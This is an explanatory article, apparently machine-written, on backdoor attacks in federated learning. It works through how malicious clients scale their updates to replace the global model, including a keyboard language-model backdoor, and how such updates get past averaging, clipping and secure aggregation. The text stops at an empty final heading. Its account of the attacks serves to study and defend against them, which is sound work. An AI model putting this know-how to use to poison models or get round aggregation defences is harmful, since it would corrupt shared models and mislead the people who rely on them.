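# Weight scaling in federated backdoor attacks: what secure aggregation, differential privacy and outlier detection do to it

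## How does federated learning combine updates, and what is a backdoor?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change to a central server, which averages the changes and applies the average to the shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, since what people type and photograph is useful training material but very private. By 2024, Google, Apple and Meta all had production systems, and Google was using its own to train next-word prediction in Gboard, its Android keyboard (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024, *Federated Learning in Practice*).

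Because the server cannot see clients' data, it also cannot check what a client trained on, or whether it trained at all. A malicious client can exploit this to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that makes the model give an attacker-chosen output on certain inputs and work normally on the rest. How much one client can achieve depends first on the formula the server uses to combine updates.

### One round of training

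Training runs in rounds, and Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) describe the usual sequence in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*. The server selects some of the currently eligible clients; a phone may qualify only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. The selected clients download the current global model. Each then trains its copy on local data, normally by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) in small steps, each reducing the error on a few examples. The client then subtracts the model it received from its trained model. The difference, one number per parameter, is its update, which it uploads to the server. The server uses the average of the updates to change the global model, and the next round starts from the result. Because some phones drop out midway, the server in Google's production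 system typically selected 130% of the target number of clients, according to *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019).

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, write the averaging rule in this form:

w(t+1) = w(t) + η · Σ nₖΔₖ / Σ nₖ

w(t) is the list of the global model's parameters at the start of round t, and w(t+1) is the list at the end of it. Δₖ is the update from client k, and nₖ is the number of training examples that client holds, so a client with more data has more weight in the average. Both sums run over the clients the server selected in that round. η (eta) is the server's learning rate. The server applies the whole average at η = 1 and a tenth of it at η = 0.1.

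In a simple example, a model has one parameter, currently 2.0, and three clients with 100, 100 and 200 examples send updates of +0.4, −0.2 and +0.1. The weighted sum is 40 − 20 + 20 = 40, and dividing by the 400 examples gives 0.1, so with η = 1 the parameter moves to 2.1. The first client's update of 0.4 contributes only 0.1 to the result, and the other two contributions cancel. Averaging shrinks a malicious client's update in the same way.

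The formula doesn't limit the size of Δₖ, so a client that multiplies its update by ten contributes ten times as much to the average. The number by which an attacker multiplies its update is called the scaling factor. If the server relies on clients to report nₖ, a compromised client can also gain influence by lying about the size of its dataset, as Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*. Weighting all clients equally prevents this but doesn't stop an attacker from scaling its update. The formula requires only totals, so it works under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server the sum of the updates but no individual update.

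Differences in notation between papers can mislead. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gives every client equal weight and divides by the total number of clients instead of the number in the round. For a task with about 80,000 clients and 100 in each round, its learning rate of 800 corresponds to η = 1 in the formula above.

### How many clients, and how different they are

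Avent and colleagues put a typical phone deployment at between a million and ten billion devices, with 50 to 5,000 taking part in each round and 500 to 10,000 rounds before the model converges. Larger rounds bring diminishing returns, and in Google's early experience a few hundred devices per round were enough for most models. Recent rounds are nevertheless larger. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese language model for Gboard that trained for 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones in each round. Of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point, 8.5 million contributed. They made 19.5 million contributions, a little over two each on average, and with equal weights each contribution counted for 1/6,500 of its round's average.

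The same paper presents a successor system in which phones upload encrypted training data and Google's servers train the model inside trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that the machine's operator cannot read. Scaling requires a client to compute its own update, so a phone in this system cannot do it, although it could still send bad data.

Organisations also use that design. A federation of hospitals or banks might have only 2 to 100 members, with most or all of them taking part in every round. In a federation of ten, one member already supplies a tenth of the average without scaling up its update.

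Clients also differ in the data they hold. Data are independent and identically distributed (IID) when every example is drawn separately from the same source. Client data are non-IID because each phone reflects one person's habits, in one place, over one stretch of time. Avent and colleagues give some examples. People who write the same words slant their letters differently. Pictures of kangaroos come from Australia or from zoos. Parked cars have snow on them in winter in some parts of a country and never in others. Some clients also hold far more data than the rest.

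Honest updates therefore differ in direction and size. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that a model trained on one client's small dataset tends to overfit it, drift away from the global model and perform badly by itself. They explain that the average is accurate because these deviations offset one another. This variation makes malicious updates harder to spot, because an unusual update may well come from an unusual but honest user, and federated learning exists partly to learn from such users.

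### What counts as a backdoor

The standard image example comes from Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their attacker wanted the model to label green cars as birds and everything else, including other cars, correctly. Any picture of a green car activates this backdoor, so nobody has to alter the photograph. Other backdoors need a trigger added to the input. The example in *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for these attacks, is a fixed white patch, and the model assigns the attacker's class to any image that carries it.

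In next-word prediction, the trigger is the start of a sentence. After "pasta from Astoria is", a backdoored keyboard model suggests "delicious", but otherwise makes its usual suggestions. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that people trust such suggestions and that even a single suggested word may change someone's opinion of a person or a brand.

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. Main-task accuracy is the model's accuracy on the task it is meant to perform. Backdoor accuracy, which many papers call attack success rate, is the share of the attacker's target inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Backdoor accuracy depends a good deal on how experimenters measure it. For green cars, Bagdasaryan and colleagues kept three pictures out of the attacker's training data, made 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of them, and counted how many the model classified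 as birds, so the test images showed only three original scenes. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, leave out inputs that already belong to the target class. Including such inputs can inflate the score. In one of the 2018 experiments, an attack that failed completely still scored 10% because a tenth of the images really were birds. Main-task accuracy also helps in interpreting backdoor accuracy. A backdoor accuracy of 50% is high for a word predictor whose best main-task accuracy is around 20%.

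An untargeted attack, unlike a backdoor, aims only to reduce the model's overall accuracy. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, simulated one on a handwriting-recognition task with plain averaging. When 0.01% of clients sent manipulated updates, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 73.4%. Sun and colleagues consider untargeted attacks easier to detect than backdoors, because overall performance drops. Shejwalkar and colleagues disagree, at least about small drops, because a company whose model reaches 80% can't know that it could have reached 85%. Both can be right, since a large drop is easier to notice than a loss of a few points. A successful backdoor can't be detected from main-task accuracy, because the attacker has trained the model to preserve it.

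The line between targeted and untargeted attacks is blurred. Avent and colleagues observe that a backdoor would amount to an untargeted attack if its target feature appeared in every test input.

### Poisoned data and poisoned updates

An attacker can corrupt a client through data poisoning or model poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training examples, for instance by relabelling pictures of green cars as birds, and the client's ordinary software computes the update from them. In model poisoning, the attacker breaks into the client and alters the update itself. Avent and colleagues treat data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning, since bad data also leads to a bad update, but bad data cannot produce every bad update. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function max(x, y). Its gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, so no training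 data can make it 50, but an attacker who writes the update directly can set it to 50.

Scaling therefore requires model poisoning. Poisoned data can make an update somewhat larger (Shejwalkar and colleagues found that more mislabelled examples produce larger updates), but an attacker who controls only the data cannot multiply the update by a chosen factor. In practice, attackers train on poisoned data to create the backdoor, then manipulate the update so that the backdoor survives averaging. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) class these combinations as hybrid attacks in *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of poisoning attacks.

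A backdoor attack needs far fewer malicious clients when they scale their updates than when they only poison their training data. In the word-prediction task of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 8 malicious clients out of about 80,000 were enough for 50% backdoor accuracy with scaled updates. Data poisoning needed at least fifty times as many. The paper's introduction gives 400 clients, while its results section gives 2.5% of clients, which would be about 2,000.

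However, phones are hard to compromise. Data poisoning, which requires changing what a phone records, is easier than model poisoning, which requires defeating the phone's operating system. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate, from expert judgement rather than measurement, that the realistic share of compromised clients is up to 0.1% for data poisoning and up to 0.01% for model poisoning. At the lower share, about 3,550 of the 35.5 million phones available for the Japanese keyboard model would be compromised. If the server selected phones uniformly, it would receive about two malicious updates every three rounds.

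### Norm and clipping

An update is a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and its norm is its length. The usual norm is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the update (3, 4), it is √(9 + 16) = 5. Real updates have millions of entries (2.7 million for the image classifier of Bagdasaryan and colleagues), but the calculation is the same.

Clipping shrinks any update whose norm exceeds a bound until its norm equals the bound. With a bound of 2, the server or the client's own software multiplies the update (3, 4), which has norm 5, by 2/5 to get (1.2, 1.6). The direction stays the same. An update of (0.6, 0.8) has norm 1 and passes unchanged. If an attacker multiplies (3, 4) by ten and sends (30, 40), clipping reduces it to (1.2, 1.6) as well, so the attacker gains nothing from the multiplication. Differentially private training also starts by clipping updates,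 then adds random noise.

What counts as a long update depends on the model and its training. For example, when Sun and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, 90% of the honest updates had norms below 2 in most rounds.

### What the attacker controls

From here on, "the attacker" means someone with complete control over one or a few clients, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues defined the term. The attacker chooses those clients' training data and training procedure, can change their updates before sending them, and can adapt from round to round. The attacker sees the global model whenever the server selects one of these clients, but does not decide when that happens. Lian and colleagues consider control of several clients the realistic case, and mention compromised fleets of devices, fake identities and colluding organisations.

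The attacker controls neither the server nor how it combines updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues remark that an app insider who could corrupt a quarter of all clients would probably control the server too. An insider with that control would not need to scale updates.

The attacker also does not control the other clients, which train correctly on whatever data they have. If that data includes correctly labelled examples of the attacker's targets, training on them works against the backdoor. Sun and colleagues let honest clients hold such examples, while Bagdasaryan and colleagues arranged their image data so that only the attacker held pictures with the backdoor feature.

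## Why does an attacker scale up an update, and by how much?

Averaging gives each client only a small share of the change to the global model. The averaging rule above multiplies client k's update Δₖ by cₖ = η·nₖ/Σn, where Σn is the number of examples held by all the clients in the round, so the update moves the global model by only cₖΔₖ. The attacker scales up the update to undo this dilution, and a factor of 1/cₖ undoes it exactly.

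In an example round with 100 selected clients, equal weights and η = 1, every client's coefficient is 1/100. Honest updates have norms near 2. The attacker has trained a backdoored model that differs from the global model by a vector of norm 2. If the attacker submits that vector unscaled, the global model moves by 0.02. To move it by the full 2, the attacker has to multiply the update by 100 and submit a vector of norm 200, about a hundred times as long as an honest one.

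An unscaled backdoor moves the model by 0.02, a tenth of what the honest clients contribute even when their updates mostly cancel. If their 99 updates point in unrelated directions, the sum has a norm of about 2 × √99, or 20, and dividing by 100 leaves 0.2. After scaling, the backdoor's contribution is ten times that of the honest clients.

### Deriving the factor

Suppose the attacker controls client 1 and wants the next global model to be w*, a model that contains the backdoor. Separating client 1 from the rest of the sum gives

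w(t+1) = w(t) + c₁Δ₁ + Σ cₖΔₖ

where the sum now runs over the other clients only. Setting the left side to w* and solving for the attacker's update gives

Δ₁ = (1/c₁)·(w* − w(t)) − (1/c₁)·Σ cₖΔₖ

The first term is the attacker's trained update multiplied by 1/c₁. The second cancels the updates the other clients send in the same round. The attacker can't see those updates, so the usual attack, called model replacement, drops the second term and sends only the first. The new global model is then w* plus the honest clients' combined contribution, so it is close to w* if that contribution is small.

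Sun and colleagues write the factor as Σnₖ/(η·n₁). Bagdasaryan and colleagues write it as n/η, because they divide by n, the number of clients in the whole federation. Both equal 1/c₁, the reciprocal of the client's coefficient.

The factor for a particular experiment has to be calculated using the paper's own definition of η, the server's learning rate. The CIFAR-10 task of Bagdasaryan and colleagues had 100 clients, 10 of which took part in each round, and η was 1 in their notation. The factor was therefore 100. A plain average of ten updates would need a factor of only 10, but this server applied a tenth of each round's average, which Sun and colleagues would write as η = 0.1. In the word-prediction task, dividing 83,293 clients by a learning rate of 800 gives 104, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues round to 100.

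### One client can set any linear average

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved a more general result in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), before anyone had published a backdoor attack on federated learning. They studied distributed training in which some machines are Byzantine, meaning that they may send anything. If the server multiplies each vector it receives by a fixed non-zero number and adds the results, a single Byzantine machine can make the sum equal any vector. The one-line proof is the formula for Δ₁ above with both terms kept.

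The three-client example from the previous section shows what the second term does. The parameter stood at 2.0, and the first client, here the attacker, held 100 of the 400 examples, so its coefficient was 1/4. The other two clients' contributions canceled, so the attacker would send 4 × 1.0 = 4.0 to bring the parameter to 3.0. If the third client sends +0.3 instead of +0.1, the honest contributions add up to +0.1, and the attacker needs to send only 3.6 to reach 3.0. An attacker who didn't know about the change would still send 4.0, and the parameter would land on 3.1.

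Blanchard and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the other machines' vectors, which a compromised phone doesn't have. They were also concerned with sabotage, where the attacker wants to stop training from converging and doesn't need precision. Their finding that no choice of weights makes averaging safe still applies to backdoors. The paper notes that a server could set the malicious client's weight to zero, but the server would first have to identify that client.

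### One malicious client in one round

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on image classification and word prediction, without any defence. For the image task, they divided CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images unevenly among the clients to imitate non-IID data. For word prediction, each client was a Reddit user with between 150 and 500 posts in November 2017. They trained the global model until it was close to its final main-task accuracy (92% for images and 19% for words). Then one malicious client scaled its update by a factor of 100 in a single round, and the researchers followed the model for another 95 rounds.

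Backdoor accuracy rose immediately to almost 100% on both tasks, and main-task accuracy did not change. The backdoor did not appear when the malicious client only poisoned its data. When the client trained ten trigger sentences together, the global model reached at least 90% backdoor accuracy on each immediately after the attack, and main-task accuracy fell by less than 1%. Training all ten produced an update with a larger norm than training a single backdoor.

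The factor need not be exact. On the word task, a factor of 100 gave 100% backdoor accuracy, and smaller factors also gave high accuracy. The factor sets how far the global model moves towards the attacker's. In the running example, a factor of 50 moves it halfway, with a submitted norm of 100, and a backdoor may already work at that point. Factors above 100 overshoot, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that they did not break main-task accuracy. The size needed for full replacement is therefore a poor guide to the smallest update a defender should worry about.

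The submitted norm also depends on how much the model has to change to learn the attacker's chosen backdoor. With a factor of 80, the update that taught the model to finish "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious" had a norm of 53.3, so its norm before scaling was only about 0.67. Changing the final word to the rarer "palatable" raised the submitted norm to 89.5, and changing it to the more common "amazing" lowered it to 37.3. Keeping "delicious" but replacing "is" with the rarer "tastes" lowered the norm from 53.3 to 26.7.

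### How many clients scaling saves

Attackers who control several clients get more chances to take part. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured mean backdoor accuracy over 100 rounds for different shares of malicious clients. On the image task, scaling with 1% of clients did as well as data poisoning with 20%. On the word task, 8 malicious clients, or 0.01% of the total, were enough.

The paper gives two conflicting counts for data poisoning on that task. The 2.5% of clients in the results section is the one to use because it accompanies the experiment. By that count, data poisoning needs about 250 times as many clients as model replacement. The introduction to an early version gives a third figure, 4,000 clients. The abstract of the version that Bagdasaryan and colleagues published in 2020 contains no number of clients, only the claim that model replacement greatly outperforms data poisoning,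 which is true on any of the three figures.

### Boosting in every round

Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) came up with scaling independently in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* and called it explicit boosting. Their main experiment had ten clients, one of them malicious, and all ten took part in every round. They trained a classifier on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothes and shoes, which was split evenly among the clients. The attacker wanted the model to label one particular sandal as a sneaker. Each client's update made up a tenth of the average, so the attacker multiplied its update by 10.

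By the second round the global model gave the wrong label with a confidence of 0.63, rising to 0.93 in the third round and 0.99 in the fourth. The model still converged with good accuracy on ordinary pictures. Without boosting, even 1,000 mislabelled copies of the sandal in the malicious client's training data had no effect on how the global model classified it. Misclassifying one picture is a much easier goal than misclassifying every green car, but boosting made as sharp a difference here as in the other paper.

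Bhagoji and colleagues also tried to recover the term that the usual attack drops. Their attacker estimated the honest clients' combined contribution from what it had seen in the previous round. Taking the estimate into account during training raised confidence in the second round from 0.63 to 0.82. When the attacker instead subtracted the estimate from the finished update, as the formula of Blanchard and colleagues prescribes, the attack succeeded less often and the global model had trouble converging. This is probably because the estimate was inexact and the attacker multiplies any error in it by the same large factor as the rest of the update.

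Bagdasaryan and colleagues scale the whole update, including whatever the malicious client learned about the main task, whereas Bhagoji and colleagues boost only the part that serves the backdoor. Bhagoji and colleagues object that scaling the whole update doesn't work before the global model has converged. Bagdasaryan and colleagues did test earlier rounds, and found that the attack still inserted the backdoor but that it faded sooner. The main experiment by Bhagoji and colleagues didn't measure how long a backdoor lasts without renewal, because the malicious client took part in every round and could renew it each time. Their results therefore show that boosting can work early in training, but not that a single early attack would last.

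The factor of 10 was specific to averaging. Bhagoji and colleagues repeated the experiment with Krum. Under this rule, from Blanchard and colleagues, the server adopts only the update closest to its nearest neighbours, so there is no dilution to undo. The malicious client used a factor of 2 and an update trained to resemble honest ones, and the server selected it in 26 of 40 rounds. When the server instead took the median of each parameter, an update with no boosting produced the wrong label with a confidence near 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds. Replacing the average therefore removes the reason to scale but does not necessarily remove the backdoor.

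### What the attacker has to guess

Even against plain averaging, the attacker usually has to guess 1/c, because it depends on η, the number of clients and their weights, which the server doesn't need to send to phones. If clients are weighted by their number of examples, the clients in a round hold 10,000 examples in total and η = 1, a client with 400 examples needs a factor of 25, and a client with 50 needs 200. Smaller factors often work, and larger ones did little harm to the model in the experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, so a rough guess may be good enough. However, a guess that is too high makes the update longer and easier to notice.

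The attacker has less room for error with the honest clients' combined contribution. The derivation assumes that it is small, which Sun and colleagues say requires the model to have "sufficiently converged". Early in training, all the clients are teaching the model the same things, such as common words or basic shapes, so their updates point in similar directions. In the running example, 99 honest updates of norm 2 that all pointed the same way would move the model by 1.98, about as far as the fully scaled backdoor does. Late in training, each client's update mostly reflects the quirks of its own data, and the average shrinks towards the 0.2 calculated earlier. If the attacker strikes early, the model therefore ends up well away from w*, and the next few rounds push it further away.

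### Waiting for a turn

A malicious client can act only in rounds for which the server selects it. Sun and colleagues suggest that a realistic phone deployment has 10 million clients or more, with 100 to 1,000 in each round. If an attacker controls 1,000 phones out of 10 million and the server selects 1,000 at random, the average number of malicious phones per round is 1,000 × 1,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.1, and about one round in ten includes at least one. A single compromised phone would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being selected in each round, and about a 26% chance of being selected at least once in 3,000 rounds of training.

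Doubling the number of clients selected per round doubles the expected number of malicious ones but halves each client's coefficient. With 1,000 clients per round, full replacement takes a factor of 1,000, and the backdoor update from the running example would have a norm of 2,000. If several malicious clients are selected in the same round, they can split the scaling factor between them, as both Sun and colleagues and Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume in their experiments. Two malicious clients in the running example would each need a factor of 50.

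Sun and colleagues tested how often an attacker needs to take part, using handwritten digits and 30 clients per round, which gives a scaling factor of about 30. The attacker tried to make the model classify 7s written by 30 particular people as 1s. They compared attacking in every round, equivalent to compromising 3.3% of all clients, with attacking in every tenth round, equivalent to 0.33%. The backdoor became less effective as the compromised share fell below 1%, and they concluded that reasonable success requires a large number of malicious clients.

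This seems to contradict the 0.01% that was enough on the word task, but the shares are hard to compare because the rounds differ in size. It is more useful to compare how often attackers are selected. With 100 clients selected per round, eight malicious clients among 83,293 get about one turn in a hundred rounds, a tenth as many as the less frequent attacker had in the digit experiment. They still achieved a mean backdoor accuracy of 50%, probably because the backdoors in the two experiments faded at different speeds. Honest clients in the digit experiment held correctly labelled sevens from the targeted writers, and each round of training on them repaired the model. Few Reddit users write about pasta from Astoria, so honest training on the word task probably did less to remove the backdoor.

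### How later training wears a backdoor away

After the single attack on the word and image models, backdoor accuracy fell as honest training continued, faster for some backdoors than others. The backdoor meant to make the model complete "like driving" with "Jeep" faded faster than most but still worked for more than 20 rounds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspect that honest clients' own sentences overwrote it. Among the image backdoors, cars in front of vertically striped walls worked better than green cars, perhaps because green cars look more like honest clients' pictures.

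Word backdoors have a structural advantage. In the model that Bagdasaryan and colleagues used, 94% of the parameters are word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each represent a word. A client changes only the embeddings of words that occur in its own data. If the trigger is made of rare words, hardly any honest client changes the parameters that hold the backdoor.

In the image models, backdoor accuracy dropped steeply just after the attack and then climbed again with no further help from the attacker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain that their attacker had made small, careful changes to stay near the global model, and most models very close to the resulting model did not contain the backdoor. Honest clients, who train in bigger steps, soon moved the global model away from that model. But the attack had already shifted it in the backdoor's general direction, so it tended to settle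 on another model that had the backdoor. If a server tested for a backdoor during the dip and found nothing, one could still appear a few rounds later.

The pasta backdoor disappeared quickly when it was inserted in the very early rounds of a 10,000-round training run, but tended to last for a long time when it was inserted after about round 1,000. Together with the odds of selection, this favours an attacker who controls many clients and can wait over one who has a single phone and must use whichever round it is selected for.

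### Claiming to have more data

In the coefficient η·nₖ/Σn, nₖ is the client's number of training examples, which the client often reports itself. Servers weight by this count because it can greatly speed up convergence to an accurate model, as Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler (2020) note in *Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting*. But a client that overstates its count raises its coefficient and so needs less scaling, or none.

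If each of the 100 clients in the running example holds 100 examples and the malicious one claims to hold 9,900, its coefficient rises from 1/100 to 1/2. It can then fully replace the model by scaling its update by a factor of 2, to a norm of 4. If it claims 990,000, its coefficient is 0.99, and the unscaled backdoor update, with its ordinary norm of 2, replaces the model almost completely. Unlike scaling, a false count also shrinks the honest clients' contributions, because the coefficients always add up to one, so the attacker no longer has to wait for those contributions to cancel out.

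A limit on the norm of each update would miss this attack because the update's norm is ordinary, so the server has to limit the weights as well. According to Portnoy and colleagues, earlier research on malicious clients mostly ignored differences in the amount of data or assumed that the server already knew the true counts. They propose truncating the reported weights before averaging. In the example, if the server cut every claim above 200 examples down to 200, the liar's coefficient could not exceed about 2%, and replacement would again take a factor of about 50. A low truncation point also reduces the influence of honest clients who have a lot of data. In their experiments, the method struck a good balance between model quality and robustness, and they proved that a server can apply it to a random sample of the clients' weights. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust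 Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, go further and have the system learn the weights during training, so that a client's influence no longer has to depend on its own report.

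## Does secure aggregation stop a scaled update or hide it?

Secure aggregation hides a scaled update but does not stop it. Scaling works by changing the sum of the updates, and the protocol gives the server exactly that sum.

Servers use secure aggregation because updates leak private data. In a next-word model, some parameters change only when a particular word occurs in a client's text, so anyone who can read the client's update can list the words that person has recently typed. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, point out that the server needs only two totals for a training step: the sum of the weighted updates and the sum of the example counts. From these it can learn that at least one client typed a word, but not which client. Each client's example count is hidden too, so the server can't pick out a client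 that overstates how much data it has.

### Turning updates into integers

The protocol adds random numbers, called masks, to the updates, which must therefore consist of integers. *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (Bonawitz, Salehi and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual conversion. The server or an engineer chooses a limit t before the round. Each client clips every entry of its update separately to the range from −t to t, rather than clipping the update's norm. It then rounds each entry to one of κ (kappa) evenly spaced levels, numbered from 0 for −t to κ − 1 for t.

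From then on, all arithmetic is modulo k, which means that numbers start again from 0 when they reach k, as hours do on a clock. The levels of n clients add up to at most n(κ − 1), so k = nκ leaves room for every total that honest clients can produce. (The letters t and k come from the 2019 paper and have nothing to do with round t and client k in the averaging rule.)

For example, suppose three clients, A, B and C, train a model with one parameter, with t = 0.5 and κ = 11. The levels are then 0.1 apart, so an update of −0.5 becomes 0, an update of zero becomes 5, and +0.5 becomes 10. The modulus k is 3 × 11 = 33. If the clients' updates are +0.1, −0.2 and +0.2, their integers are 6, 3 and 7, which add up to 16. Each integer includes an offset of 5, so the server subtracts 15. The remaining 1 stands for +0.1, the correct sum.

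### Masks that cancel

Each pair of clients agrees on a random number from 0 to 32. One client adds the number to its input and the other subtracts it. Suppose A and B agree on 20, A and C on 9, and B and C on 14.

| Client | Input | Masks | Message to the server (modulo 33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | +20, +9 | 2 |
| B | 3 | −20, +14 | 30 |
| C | 7 | −9, −14 | 17 |

The messages add up to 49, which is 16 modulo 33. The masks cancel because each one is added once and subtracted once. The server learns nothing from a single message, since the random masks make every number from 0 to 32 equally likely whatever the input was.

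A real update has millions of entries, and each needs its own masks. Exchanging all the masks would multiply the traffic. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017), each pair of clients instead agrees on one short secret. Both clients feed it into the same pseudorandom generator and get the same long list of masks.

### When a client drops out

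Suppose A loses its connection before sending its message. The server has 30 and 17, which add up to 14 modulo 33, although the inputs of B and C add up to 10. The difference comes from the masks that B and C share with A, which A's message would have cancelled.

In case a client drops out, each one splits the secret key used to compute its masks into shares and distributes them among the other clients before sending any masked input. Rebuilding the key requires a minimum number of shares, and fewer reveal nothing about it. If A disappears, the server collects enough shares from the remaining clients to rebuild A's key, recalculates A's masks and removes them from the total.

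But if A was only slow, its message of 2 may arrive after the server has worked out A's masks, and the server could then calculate A's input. To prevent this, each client adds a second, personal mask, which the example above leaves out, and distributes shares of that too. For any one client, the server may ask for shares of either the pairwise key or the personal mask, and honest clients never hand over both.

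Dropouts slow the server down because it has to rebuild the missing clients' masks. In the 2017 tests, with 500 clients and 100,000 entries per update, the server needed 2 seconds when every client finished and 62 seconds when 10% dropped out. *LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies this rebuilding as a major bottleneck for large groups of clients.

### The same sum with one scaled input

If C is malicious and multiplies its update of +0.2 by 5, it enters +1.0, twice the limit t. That value corresponds to the integer 15, whereas an honest client can enter at most 10. With the same masks as before, C sends 25 instead of 17.

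The server receives 2, 30 and 25, which add up to 57, or 24 modulo 33. After subtracting the offset of 15, the server gets a sum of +0.9 instead of +0.1. The message 25 looks no more suspicious than 17 did. The total doesn't look suspicious either, because three honest clients with updates of +0.3 each would have produced the same one.

C's ordinary software would have clipped +1.0 to +0.5. An attacker who controls the client can skip that step, and nothing else in the basic protocol checks the input. Bonawitz and colleagues stated in 2017 that their protocol doesn't verify that inputs lie within any bounds, and that a client that exceeds its range can have "disproportionate impact" on the result. They expected to notice obviously malformed totals and rerun the protocol with other clients, but they warned that a client that doubled its real values might be hard to detect.

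### How much room one client has

The 2017 paper doesn't state how large a value one client can enter, but its arithmetic implies a limit. When k = nκ, each entry of the total can lie between about −nt and +nt, a range the protocol reserves for n clients contributing up to t each. If the other clients' contributions mostly cancel out, a single client can use nearly all of that range. In the example, A and B together contribute −0.1 and the server can read totals up to +1.7, so C could enter as much as +1.8.

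Model replacement needs about the same range of values. With equal weights and η = 1, the scaling factor is n, so if every entry of the unscaled update is at most t, every entry of the scaled update is at most nt.

Any modulus large enough for every possible honest total is also large enough for full replacement. If n honest clients all happened to send the attacker's unscaled update, the total would be n times that update, and the protocol has to be able to represent it. One client that sends n times the update produces the same total when the other contributions cancel.

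In the CIFAR-10 task of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the scaling factor was ten times the number of clients per round, so the scaled update would fit only if the attacker's unscaled entries were below about t/10. Many entries probably are, because an update of norm 2 spread over that model's 2.7 million parameters has a typical entry of about 0.001, while t must be large enough for the largest entries of honest clients.

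Some systems have much more room than nκ. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) describes a system with a modulus of 2³². With 16-bit inputs, that would leave room for 65,536 clients, far more than a federation of hospitals would have.

Even if clients could not exceed t, the limit would be loose. An update with 2.7 million entries, all at a limit of 0.01, has a norm of about 16, eight times the norm of 2 of honest updates in the running example.

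### What happens beyond that room

If C multiplies its update by 15, it submits +3.0, encoded as the integer 35. The total is then 44, which wraps around to 11, so the server reads −0.4 instead of the true sum of +2.9 and moves the parameter in the wrong direction.

In a real model, every entry whose total exceeds the range comes out wrong by a multiple of k levels. If this happens to many entries, the new global model bears little relation to the attacker's, so it loses main-task accuracy without gaining the intended backdoor. This conclusion follows from the arithmetic, not from a published experiment. Wraparound therefore limits useful scaling, but under k = nκ the limit is roughly the scaling needed for full replacement.

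Some newer protocols can detect an overflow. In Zhou (2026), *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning*, each client computes a short tag from its update, two servers add up the tags, and the clients check the result against the new model. The check fails if the total has overflowed. A scaled update that stays within range passes, because the malicious client computes a correct tag for the update it sends. "Verifiable" means that clients can check the servers' addition, and Zhou assumes that the clients follow the protocol.

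### A tighter modulus

Even without attacks to consider, engineers have reason to choose a smaller modulus, because it reduces the data each client sends. With 1,024 clients and 16-bit inputs, a modulus of k = nκ makes every masked entry 26 bits long. If clients compress each entry to a single bit, masking expands it to 11 bits. Most of this range normally goes unused because honest updates partly cancel. The autotuned scheme that Bonawitz and colleagues published in 2019 fits the range to the sum that actually occurs.

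At the start of a round, the server sends every client the same random rotation. Rotating an update leaves its norm unchanged but spreads it over all the entries, which then follow an approximately normal distribution. The clients round their entries to levels without clipping them first, then reduce them modulo k. Entries of the total that wrapped around distort the bell curve in a predictable way, so the server can estimate from the total how wide the curve would have been without wrapping. It then sets t for the next round so that an entry of the total wraps only with a small chosen probability. In tests on CIFAR-10 with ten clients per round, k was 256. Making wraparound too unlikely reduced accuracy, because the levels had to be further apart.

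The experiments included no malicious clients, but the running example gives an idea of the effect on scaling. In that example, the sum of the honest updates has a norm of about 20 late in training. Suppose the server has tuned the range to four standard deviations of such a sum, and the backdoor update points in a different direction from the honest updates.

| Scaling factor | Norm of the malicious update | Entries of the total that wrap around |
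|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.006% |
| 10 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 100 | 43% |
| 100 | 200 | 69% |

With k = nκ, all four updates would normally fit. With the tuned range, an update scaled for full replacement scrambles most of the model. An update scaled by 10, which moves the model a tenth of the way to the attacker's, gets through almost intact.

A tuned modulus is still a poor substitute for a norm bound. The range has to be wide enough for the honest sum, which early in training can have about the same norm as a fully scaled update, so the range has room for such an update too. The server also sets the next range from a total that includes the malicious update, so an oversized sum in one round tends to widen the range in the next. When entries wrap, the honest clients' work in that round is lost as well, whereas clipping would shrink only the malicious update.

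### What "secure" promises

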